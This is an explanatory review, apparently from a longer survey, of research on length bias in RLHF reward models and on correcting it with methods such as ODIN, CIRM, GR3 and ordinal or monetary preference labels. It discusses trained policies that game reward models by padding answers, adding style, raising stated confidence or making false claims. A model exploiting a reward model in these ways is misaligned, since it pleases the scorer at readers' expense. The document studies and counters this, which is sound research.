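ODIN's drawbacks look smaller in the trained policies. The starting model's answers averaged 198 tokens, and ordinary training raised this to 261. With ODIN the average was 206, and GPT-4o judged the ordinary policy's answers better in 31 percent of comparisons and ODIN's better in 28 percent, with the rest tied. With balanced data the average fell to 125 tokens, well below the starting model's, and the ordinary policy won 45 percent of comparisons to the balanced-data policy's 25 percent.

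Bu and colleagues' own method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), puts some of the length score back. A third head reads only the prompt and sets a weight p(x), so the final score is

q + p(x) · l

A request for a detailed explanation can then earn more credit for length than a request for a single fact. The resulting policy averaged 228 tokens and beat the ordinary policy by 37 to 28 percent. ALBM was more accurate than balancing and ODIN in every test, including four further tests with other datasets and base models. In three of those four, the uncorrected reward model was 0.3 to 1.7 points more accurate than ALBM.

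### Correcting the score after training

Developers who already have a reward model can subtract a charge for length from its scores:

r′ = r − λ · length

A penalty of λ points per word changes the weight on length in the drift formula from w to w − λ. In the earlier example, the reward model added 0.002 points per word and the policy's answers grew by 50 words. A penalty of 0.002 would cancel that growth, and 0.004 would make the answers 50 words shorter than the starting model's. Choosing λ is difficult because longer answers may score higher partly because of their extra content, and the penalty removes that credit too.

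Huang and colleagues proposed a more flexible version in 2024. They use regression to estimate how the average score rises with length, then subtract the estimated curve from the scores.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares both methods with its own, CIRM, which changes the reward model's internal calculation instead of its final score. The researchers ran 500 RewardBench examples through the model and recorded the activation of every neuron, meaning each intermediate number the model computes. They also measured five features of each answer: its length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and word overlap with the prompt. For each feature, they picked the neurons whose activations correlated most strongly with it, positively or negatively. When the model scores a new answer, CIRM replaces those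 neurons' activations with their medians over the 500 examples.

The score gap between two answers becomes

r(A, m\*) − r(B, m\*)

where m\* stands for the fixed medians. The chosen neurons have the same values for both answers, so they can no longer put one ahead. The method changed 1.7 percent of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with two billion parameters, and fewer than 0.1 percent of those in a larger one called FsfairX.

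CIRM had little effect on length bias. On pairs whose better answer was shorter, FsfairX's accuracy was 77.9 percent without correction and 78.0 percent with CIRM. The simple penalty raised it to 85.1 percent and the regression to 86.0 percent, but both lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on pairs whose better answer was longer. That trade-off was worthwhile for this reward model, although Shinoda and colleagues present CIRM as a way to avoid it. Overall accuracy rose by about three points with either of the simpler methods and by 0.1 points with CIRM.

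The regression could also overcorrect badly. On RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of right and wrong answers, it raised FsfairX's accuracy from 50 to 80 percent when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. But when the right answer was more elaborate, accuracy fell from 88 to 60 percent, so the corrected model chose the plainer wrong answer about 40 percent of the time.

The researchers next used each reward model to label pairs of answers and trained chat models on the labeled pairs with DPO. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with labels from GRM. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers against its own, and the first column gives the results adjusted for length.

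| Labels from | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.1% | 32.1% | 1,968 |
| GRM | 37.5% | 47.5% | 2,193 |
| GRM with length penalty | 44.5% | 40.2% | 1,571 |
| GRM with regression | 39.8% | 47.6% | 2,119 |
| GRM with CIRM | 41.9% | 50.1% | 2,201 |

CIRM raised both win rates without shortening the answers, so brevity can't explain its benefit. The length penalty produced the highest adjusted win rate but, among the trained models, the lowest raw win rate. Which result matters more depends on whether the judge was right to prefer longer answers. With FsfairX, CIRM didn't change how often the reward model chose the longer answer, which was in about 63 percent of pairs.

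### Multiplying the reward

A subtracted penalty has another weakness, which is that the policy can earn the same bonus for shortening a useless answer as for shortening a good one. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, propose to multiply instead. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling or GR3, adjusts the rewards within each GRPO group. Each answer earns

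R · 1 / (1 + α · ℓ / ℓ̄)

where R is its reward before the adjustment, ℓ is its length, ℓ̄ is the group's average length, and α sets the strength. The table compares this with a subtracted penalty of 0.2 · ℓ / ℓ̄ when an answer of average length becomes half as long. It uses an α of one third, close to the researchers' 0.33.

| Reward before adjustment | Gain from halving the length, subtraction | Gain from halving the length, GR3 |
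|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.096 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.054 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

If a length penalty is subtracted from the reward, a policy that can't improve its answers can still raise its reward by shortening them. Li and colleagues tried subtracting penalties of different strengths, and every one made the policy quickly shorten its answers and get worse at the task. GR3 instead rewards brevity in proportion to the answer's quality. It also compares each answer's length with the group's average, so hard prompts, which tend to draw long answers from the policy, allow more words.

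Multiplication only works if rewards are never negative. An answer with a reward of −2 would get −1.5 at average length and −1.2 at twice that length, so padding would raise its reward. For chat training, Li and colleagues therefore converted each score to σ(r − r_ref), the same kind of bounded reward as PAR.

They also wanted to avoid discouraging good answers of ordinary length. They looked for the largest α at which, in about 99.9 percent of groups, an answer with the group's best reward and average length would still earn at least the group's average reward.

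The chat experiments used two Qwen3 models and a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family.

| | Arena-Hard score | Arena-Hard tokens | AlpacaEval score | AlpacaEval tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Standard GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
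| Standard GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

On Qwen3-8B, standard training doubled the average answer length on Arena-Hard, while GR3 added only seven tokens and reached a higher score. Most of the extra length was therefore not needed for the improvement that the language-model judge measured. The doubling is surprising because the rewards were bounded and Fein and colleagues had found only weak within-prompt correlations between length and score in this family. But even a weak preference for length can produce very long answers if training continues long enough.

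Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, report less favourable results for GR3, which they compared with their own method. GR3 adjusts the rewards before GRPO compares them with the group's average, so it can move an answer that training would have encouraged below the average, or one that training would have discouraged above it. Suppose a group has two answers, one with a reward of 0.80 and 300 words, the other with a reward of 0.78 and 200 words. With α at one third, GR3 changes the rewards to 0.57 and 0.62, so training now discourages the better answer.

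When Weng and colleagues applied GR3 to stored groups of answers, 11.7 percent of the answers switched sides, compared with 0.3 percent when they first converted the rewards to pass or fail. A switch can be correct, though. If the reward model gave the longer answer its lead of 0.02 only for being long, the correction should reverse the order.

Their alternative, Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping, first compares the answers on quality alone. It then takes the answers of above-average quality and adds a bonus to those shorter than that group's average length. The bonus shrinks when the better answers differ clearly in quality. It never changes whether training encourages or discourages an answer, because it goes only to answers that training already encourages.

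| | Tokens, Qwen3-4B | Quality gain kept, Qwen3-4B | Tokens, GLM-4.7-Flash | Quality gain kept, GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3,792 | – | 6,571 | – |
| Training on quality only | 4,207 | 100% | 7,199 | 100% |
| GR3 | 2,824 | 75.5% | 4,780 | 70.2% |
| Quality-gated bonus | 2,845 | 102.0% | 4,904 | 98.4% |

(The token counts include the models' written reasoning.)

Comparing answers with their starting lengths helps to explain why the two papers disagree about GR3. In Li and colleagues' chat experiments, standard training at least doubled the length of answers, and GR3 brought them back to roughly where they began. In the other paper, standard training added only about 10 percent, and GR3 made answers a quarter shorter than they were at the start, probably removing useful text along with the padding. The quality-gated bonus shortened answers almost as much without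 the loss, which suggests that it also matters which answers are shortened.

The quality figures are also questionable because they average three benchmarks, two of which rely on GPT-4.1 as judge. The third tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Training on quality alone lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's score on it from 53.0 to 40.1, so all of the gain in the average came from the two benchmarks judged by GPT-4.1.

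### Reward bias substitution

The main objection to correcting one feature is that the policy may exploit another one instead. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and a small model shows how it can happen. Suppose a reward model scores an answer by adding up its length, its confidence and its quality, while readers care only about quality. Each feature has a standard deviation of 1 among the starting model's answers. If the developers remove length from the score, the best policy under a KL penalty changes as follows:

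change in confidence = −Cov(length, confidence) / β

change in quality = −Cov(length, quality) / β

Hedges add words and lower confidence, so the first covariance could well be negative. If it is −0.5 and β is 1, removing length from the score raises the policy's average confidence by half a standard deviation. This happens even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed, because the reward for length had been encouraging hedges and the correction removed it.

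Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by what happens to quality and to the other unwanted features. They prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish the possible outcomes, even if the testers know every answer's true quality. The proof uses four starting models with the same reward model, correction and test set.

| Cov(length, confidence) | Cov(length, quality) | Outcome of removing length |
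|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | Success: quality rises and confidence stays the same |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Contaminated success: quality rises and confidence changes |
| 0.5 | Slightly above 0 | Bias substitution: quality falls and confidence changes |
| 0 | 0.5 | Overcorrection: quality falls and confidence stays the same |

The covariances are those of the starting model's answers, which aren't in the test set, so every test score is the same in all four cases. The theorem is convincing, but the categories are broader than their names suggest. The classification counts any change in an unwanted feature as a redirection, even the drop in confidence in the second and third rows, which might be an improvement.

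The proof also requires test answers that differ from the starting model's. If developers draw the test answers from the starting model and know β, they can reweight them by exp(r/β) to predict the trained policy's behaviour. The prediction becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

To look for substitution in practice, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

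| | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's levels, so the penalty must have caused the harm.

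It is less clear that pursuing confidence caused the harm. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, while accuracy on open questions fell by 15. The penalty was also severe. At λ = 8, an answer gains 8 points for being 100 tokens shorter, and an answer with an 8-point lead would win 99.97 percent of comparisons. The penalty might have damaged the answers directly by making the policy leave out useful words, and the rise in confidence could be a side effect. Either way, this would count as substitution under Lamparth and colleagues' classification.

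Shinoda and colleagues' results contain another possible example of substitution. After training on GRM's labels, Gemma-2-9B used 0.50 exclamation marks per answer, but it used 0.66 when the researchers penalised length and 0.62 when they used the regression. However, bold text became less common, and exclamation marks didn't increase when the labels came from FsfairX. The risk of substitution seems to depend on the model and the correction.

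Fixed tests can also miss simpler failures. Lamparth and colleagues applied Huang's regression to five reward models. Across pooled answers to different prompts, the average correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models all ended up favouring shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger bias than their original one for or against length. When the researchers used the corrected scores to pick the best of several answers, the length-adjusted win rate fell for two models and rose for two others.

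They propose testing the policy that results from a correction. Developers would train a policy, or pick the best of several answers, with and without the correction and from at least two starting models. They would then report changes in quality, length, confidence and sycophancy, and how far the correction changed the spread of the scores, since a smaller spread acts like a heavier KL penalty. The researchers surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve had shown a better policy but hadn't tracked the other features. Even all these measurements would rule out substitution only among the features that developers thought to measure.

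### When removing a feature helps

The same model gives a condition for success once it includes what extra words cost the reader. Suppose each word costs c points in time and attention, and the reward model adds w points per word. Removing that reward changes the policy's true value by

w · (c · Var(length) − Cov(length, quality)) / β

This is positive when c is greater than Cov(length, quality) / Var(length), which is the quality that typically comes with one more word among the starting model's answers to a prompt. The correction therefore helps when an extra word burdens readers more than the content that usually comes with it helps them. That is probably true after the first sentence of an answer about a capital city, but it may not be true until several hundred words into a travel itinerary. A correction that adapts to the prompt therefore has an advantage over a fixed penalty.

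The strength of the correction also matters, because the first words it removes are likely to be padding and later cuts are more likely to remove substance. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying partial corrections when the full one lowers quality. If a weaker correction improves the policy, the full one was too strong. If none does, the reward model needed the information that length gave about quality.

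Correcting for a feature is also safer when it is only weakly correlated with other features that the reward model overrates. Correcting for length is riskier because length varies with hedging and, in the advice that Lamparth and colleagues studied, with willingness to disagree with the user. Developers who penalise length should at least check whether the policy has become more confident or more flattering.

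Finally, the developers have to be able to measure the feature. A program can count tokens, exclamation marks and bold phrases exactly, but it needs the table of product features to count false claims about a television. If the developers have that table, they can reward accuracy directly.

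## Can the size of a preference be used without inviting exaggeration?

Most prompts have no answer key, so developers must rely on raters, who care about some improvements far more than others. A bounded reward discards much of that difference. Under PAR, polishing an answer's prose earned almost as much reward as correcting a dangerous dosage. Keeping the size of preferences would let developers prioritize correcting the dosage, provided the recorded sizes reflect how much each improvement matters.

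### When order isn't enough

Whitfill and Slocum prove that labels recording only which answer is better can't always identify the best model. Suppose two models differ on just two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to a medical question, and the second writes the better birthday poem. Two developers agree on both comparisons, so their labels are identical. But one cares more about the medical question and the other about the poem, so they prefer different models. Any training method that uses only the labels must pick the same model for both developers, so one of them gets the wrong model, however many labels of this kind they collect.

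The theorem assumes that a developer's preferences between whole models meet four conditions. The developer can compare any two models. Preferring model A to B and B to C means preferring A to C. Small changes in how often a model gives each answer don't abruptly reverse a preference. Mixing two models with the same third model doesn't change which of them is better. These conditions hold exactly when the developer ranks models by

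Σₓ Σᵧ π(y | x) · r(x, y)

for some set of scores r. RLHF maximises an average of this form, and here r includes the importance of each prompt. The conditions exclude developers who care how answers fit together, such as one who wants the same tone in every answer. Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt, leaves the ranking of models unchanged. The scores therefore need a common unit across prompts, but not a common zero.

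The theorem matters only when improving one answer means making another worse. If one available model gave the best answer to every prompt, order labels would be enough to find it. Trade-offs seem to occur in practice. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation pairs through a DPO run, and the loss rose on 27 percent of them even though the average loss fell. Some of those labels may have been wrong, so the figure doesn't measure unavoidable trade-offs. The theorem doesn't show how often order labels lead to the wrong model.

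### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum use money as the common unit. Five raters compared answers from Chatbot Arena and from Anthropic's public preference data, and stated the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The dataset has over 25,000 of these judgements. To train a reward model on them, the developers would minimise

(r(A) − r(B) − w)²

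where w is the stated amount for getting A instead of B. They would first divide each rater's amounts by their standard deviation, so that someone who names large sums for everything doesn't dominate. With accurate amounts for every pair, the highest-scoring model is also the best one, as long as an extra dollar is worth the same to a rater whatever they have already spent.

The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and real payments didn't differ greatly, but raters here had to price answers to other people's questions, which is an unusual thing to buy. Only one rater labelled each training pair, and on a small set that several raters labelled, they agreed about 67 percent of the time. But raters reported that choosing an answer and adding an amount took only about 6 to 10 percent longer than choosing alone.

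Some large amounts carry little information because any training method should rank those pairs correctly. In one of the paper's examples, a rater valued the better of two answers about data structures at 6.34, one of the higher amounts, but the worse answer consisted entirely of "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message.

### Three experiments with amounts

Whitfill and Slocum tested the amounts with a version of DPO that minimises

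(β · h − w)²

where h, as in IPO, is the shift in log-odds towards the preferred answer. The loss is lowest at h = w / β. Training therefore pushes back when the shift goes too far, but a pair worth twice as much gets twice the shift.

In the first experiment, the policy was a mixture of two models whose answers differed on only three prompts, so it was practical to ask raters which model they preferred as a whole. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 percent for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on amounts was right 91.7 percent of the time and DPO 33.3 percent. (These add up to more than 100 percent because either choice counts as right when a rater finds the models equally good.) This is the most direct test of the theorem's practical importance, and it also shows that order labels were usually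 enough. The researchers had piloted several set-ups and expanded the one with promising results, so the advantage may be somewhat overstated.

The second experiment used a reward model in place of raters. DPO used only which answer scored higher, while the new method also used the gap between the scores. The new method's policy received 50 percent more reward on average, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. But the same reward model provided the labels and scored the results, so any answer that exploited the model's mistakes would have counted as an improvement.

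The third experiment trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the human amounts. Every row of the table except the last shows how often the trained model favoured the answer the rater had chosen.

| Test | Order labels | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Substantive differences | 44.8% | 47.2% |
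| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

(Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the importance of each difference and sorted the pairs into substance and style.)

Training on amounts helped most on the pairs that raters valued most, as intended. But both models did worse than chance on substantive differences, and the rise on Arena-Hard was about ten extra wins in 500. The weight of the KL penalty, β, mattered more than the choice of labels. On all held-out pairs, the model trained on amounts scored 65 percent with β at 0.01 and 34 percent with β at 0.25. Its advantage on the pairs weighted by amount persisted at all three values of β tested.

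### Style, substance and false claims

The style result suggests that recording the size of preferences could reduce some kinds of exaggeration. If raters would pay little for bold text or a livelier tone, training a policy on those amounts rewards it less for adding them. This fits the earlier point that strength labels amplify whatever goes with strong preferences, which may be substance rather than style. But the evidence is thin, since the two percentages equal six ninths and five ninths and could have come from as few as nine pairs. "Style" also included conciseness, so a policy that learns less about style may also learn less about being brief.

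False claims, however, can look like substance. The shopping assistant's customers would presumably pay more for a claim they believed, so amounts could give a false claim more weight than a modest improvement in wording. Whitfill and Slocum don't report answer lengths or test for reward hacking. The amounts made almost no difference to truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where their two models scored 33.3 and 33.7 percent.

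Amounts can show when further improvement is worth little, which is a clear advantage over wins. Suppose nearly everyone prefers 200 words to 100, 300 to 200, and 400 to 300, but would pay $2, 50 cents and 10 cents for the three steps. If raters occasionally slip, so that each longer answer wins 95 percent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives every step a gap of about 3. At β = 1, training would multiply the odds of a 400-word answer over a 300-word one by about 20. If the scores were in dollars, it would multiply them by only 1.1.

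Raters who want to steer the model can exploit money amounts more easily than a three-grade scale, because amounts have no upper limit. Dividing by each rater's standard deviation corrects for a rater who overstates everything, but not for one who overstates only the preferences they care about. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying a fixed budget, which would discourage exaggeration without any need to detect it, because a rater who spends more on one improvement has less for the others.

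### Learning what the grades mean

Most existing datasets record grades such as "slightly better" instead of numerical amounts, and developers have had to guess what number each grade stands for. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes telling raters in the instructions what each grade means. "Slightly better", for example, would mean that 75 percent of people would prefer the answer, and the grade would then become a soft label of 0.75.

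If raters estimate these percentages correctly on average, soft labels lead to the same scores as many plain choices. They also reduce the influence of chance, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments finer grades produced more accurate reward models. However, the grade measures how reliably people prefer an answer, not how much better it is.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* learns the value of each grade from the data. Its method, ordinal regression, treats the grades as neighbouring stretches of a line and learns the thresholds between them. Let Δ be r(A) − r(B). The chance of a particular grade is

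σ(u − Δ) − σ(l − Δ)

where l and u are the thresholds below and above that grade. Suppose "slightly better" runs from 0.5 to 1.5, "better" from 1.5 to 3, and "much better" from 3 upwards. At a gap of 2, the model predicts "slightly better" 20 percent of the time, "better" 35 percent and "much better" 27 percent. The remaining 18 percent covers ties and preferences for B.

Under this loss, a mild preference no longer pushes scores apart indefinitely. For a single "slightly better" label the loss is lowest at a gap of 1, halfway between its thresholds, and for "better" it is lowest at 2.25. The top grade has no upper threshold, so its loss is

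−log σ(Δ − 3)

This is Llama 2's margin loss, except that the margin is learned instead of chosen. The score gap can therefore still grow without limit for the strongest preferences. The paper also proves that if every pair falls within the right thresholds, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. It keeps the thresholds from growing without limit by adding a penalty on their squares, but that penalty doesn't directly limit the gap on a top-grade pair.

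The researchers trained reward models on two of Nvidia's graded datasets, starting from three different language models. The version with matching thresholds for the two answers had the highest overall score in seven of twelve comparisons. RM-Bench is more useful for studying exaggeration because it varies the style of right and wrong answers. The next table shows the average results of the six reward models trained with each loss.

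| Loss | Accuracy when the wrong answer has the fancier style | Accuracy when the right answer has the fancier style |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 38% | 85% |
| Scaled | 39% | 83% |
| Soft label | 34% | 83% |
| Ordinal regression | 39% | 84% |

Reward models trained with each of the four losses still strongly favored elaborate style, and learning the thresholds did not visibly reduce this preference. A reward model can learn how far apart the grades are and still wrongly give an answer credit for its style.

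In the paper's RewardBench results, ordinal regression reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs from 433 with the plain loss to 282. The average score gap on those pairs fell from 3.8 to 0.5, and the largest from about 20 to no more than 2.5. Smaller mistakes would give a policy less to exploit. But the average and largest gaps both fell by a factor of roughly eight, as they would if all the scores had shrunk together. In that case, a developer could undo the benefit by reducing β in proportion. The comparison would be more informative if it divided the gaps on wrongly ordered pairs by the typical gap on correctly ordered ones.

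The thresholds offer some protection against raters who overstate. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed even when the researchers moved every label by one grade. If all raters inflate their grades in the same way, the thresholds can shift to compensate. But because all raters share the thresholds, the thresholds can't correct for one person who inflates only certain grades. The main experiments evaluate only the reward model, so they provide no evidence about the length or boldness of a trained policy's answers.

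### Ratings with a ceiling

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* limits the scores themselves. Its reward model gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, and the average rating serves as the score. No answer can therefore lead another by more than 8 points. The chance that A beats B is

Σₛ p_A(s) · P(B's rating is below s)

If A is equally likely to score 6 or 7, and B is equally likely to score 5 or 6, A wins 75 percent of the time.

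The model trains on which answer won, so it has to infer the size of the win. Moving some of answer A's probability from one rating to the next higher one never lowers A's chance of winning. Training therefore pushes preferred answers towards 9 and rejected answers towards 1, even when raters found them almost equal. The paper treats this as useful because it gives reinforcement learning a steep reward to follow. A steep reward also lets the policy gain more from the reward model's mistakes.

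A second version labels each answer good, normal or bad, corresponding to ratings of 7 to 9, 4 to 6 and 1 to 3. Unlike comparisons, these labels show how good each answer is, so two bad answers can both receive low scores. The first loss put each answer in the right band but did little to move its score within that band. Restoring the push towards the ends of the scale improved accuracy by 1 to 2.9 points on a benchmark of verifiable answers.

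In a test on role-playing conversations, the probabilistic ratings alone scored 64.3 percent, against 64.2 percent for the weighted-loss baseline described earlier, which the paper labels Bradley-Terry "with margin". Adding the quality labels to these ratings raised the score to 65.4 percent. On RewardBench, the quality labels also cut the calibration error from 10.6 to 5.2 percent. Judging answers separately seems to have helped more than changing the loss.

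When the researchers scored 100 good and 100 bad answers chosen by experts, the scores clustered near the two ends of the scale. That is correct for clear cases, but a split like the one in Llama 2's scores would be harmful for answers of middling quality, and the test included none. The main experiments again include no policy training.

### Response times and agreement

Raters may also reveal the strength of a preference without stating it. People often choose faster when the preference is strong, but a slow reader isn't necessarily undecided. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, therefore rank comparisons by strength only within groups where the signal should have the same meaning, such as the work of one rater. For a stronger preference with gap Δ₁ and a weaker one with gap Δ₂, the loss is

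−log( e^Δ₁ / (e^Δ₁ + e^Δ₂ + 1) ) − log( e^Δ₂ / (e^Δ₂ + 1) )

The 1 represents an imaginary tie, which is ranked last. When a group has only one comparison, the loss becomes the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The method uses only the order of the response times, so a rater who takes a break during a comparison has a limited effect on the result.

In simulations, the method needed 61 to 83 percent as much data to match the plain loss. It did poorly with real response times from the 227 crowdworkers in the MultiPref dataset. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that these times were misleading because the workers also had to explain and grade their choices. Using stated strength ("slight" or "clear") improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Using agreement among the four people who judged each pair improved accuracy by 3 points.

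The signal that worked measured how reliably people preferred an answer, not how much they cared. Agreement among raters is harder for one rater to exaggerate, because a single vote can't make the result unanimous. But measuring agreement doesn't protect against a false claim that every rater believes. Kaufmann and colleagues tested policies only on simulated robots and a driving task, and the improvements were often within the margin of error. They didn't train a language-model policy, so exaggeration in a language model's answers remains untested.

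*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses no human signal of preference strength. For chatbots that play fictional characters, it runs the reward model as a text generator and sets the margin to the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. Because this margin comes from the model being trained, it can't measure how much people care about an improvement. As written, the formula also sums log-probabilities over every token, so a longer answer usually gets a lower total, and the margin is larger when the shorter answer won. That would discourage long answers, but for a reason unrelated to what readers want.

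### Asking which preference is stronger

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* asks a simpler question than "how much better?" A labeller looks at two preferences, such as A over B on one prompt and C over D on another, and says which is stronger. If the first is stronger, then

r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D)

These are still order labels, but they compare improvements across prompts, so Whitfill and Slocum's theorem doesn't rule them out. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, enough such comparisons determine the scores except for the choice of unit and zero point.

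The loss uses the weaker preference's gap as the margin for the stronger one:

−log σ(Δ_strong − Δ_weak)

Training treats Δ_weak as a fixed number at each step, because otherwise it could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The researchers applied this to DPO and found that unlimited margins made the loss fluctuate and sometimes explode. One gap sets the minimum for another, which can raise the minimum for a third, and the labels provide no upper limit. They capped the margin at 10, which stabilises training but does little to discourage extreme gaps, because under the Bradley-Terry model a gap of 10 already means the preferred response wins 99.995 percent of the time.

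The choice of comparisons also reintroduces weighting by strength. When the researchers paired preferences at random, training updated the stronger preference in each pair, so stronger preferences were updated more often. A preference stronger than 90 percent of the others would get about nine times as many updates as one stronger than 10 percent. Giving every preference equal weight raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 71 to 80 percent but made the policy's answers worse.

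Only this paper in the group reports both human-style strength labels and the length of a language model's answers, although language models produced the labels. The table gives average answer lengths on AlpacaEval, with length-adjusted win rates in brackets.

| Model and data | Plain DPO | Scaled loss | Margin from ratings | Random comparisons of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model, full data | 1,800 (11.7%) | 1,836 (11.0%) | 1,915 (12.4%) | 1,846 (14.2%) |
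| 3B model, 5,000 pairs | 1,455 (7.7%) | 1,469 (8.1%) | 1,518 (10.4%) | 1,580 (11.1%) |
| 8B model, full data | 1,869 (10.4%) | 1,881 (11.0%) | 1,825 (11.2%) | 1,909 (14.6%) |

Using preference strength made answers longer in eight of nine comparisons with plain DPO, by as much as 9 percent. Nvidia's similar experiment had found almost no change, so the effect on length in DPO appears to be small. The ratings may already have favoured longer answers, in which case the strength labels amplified that preference. Win rates adjusted for length also rose, so added length doesn't explain the whole improvement.

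More information about preference strength wasn't always better. With 7,500 preferences, the win rate over plain DPO rose from 57 to 77 percent as comparisons per preference increased from one to four. It stayed at 77 percent with eight and fell to 72 percent with 16. The researchers suspect the policy overfitted to the inferred margins. Their judge was a reward model trained on the same ratings dataset, so it would probably miss any exaggeration that those ratings had rewarded.

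### Beyond the answers that raters compared

Better measurement can reduce exaggeration when the reward model has the gaps between its scores wrong. In the earlier example, a reward model added 0.2 points per 100 words, and the policy's answers grew by 50 words. If accurate measurements of preference size showed that the model should add only 0.05 points per 100 words on the same scale, the predicted growth would fall to about 12 words. Unlike a fixed length penalty, this correction could differ between a request for a travel itinerary and a question about the name of a capital city.

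Accurate amounts don't solve the problem of extrapolation, though. If raters priced answers of up to 300 words and the reward model extended the same small increase per word to 1,000 words, a policy under a light KL penalty could still drift toward answers of that length.

Experiments based on DPO can easily miss this drift, because the policy doesn't search for answers that the reward model overrates. In reinforcement learning, developers can respond to the drift by asking raters for new amounts on the policy's latest answers and retraining the reward model. Whitfill and Slocum's simulation suggests that training on amounts might take far fewer labels than training on wins, which would leave more of the budget for these later rounds. In those rounds, raters who see a 1,000-word answer for the first time could state how much they would pay to get the 300-word version instead.
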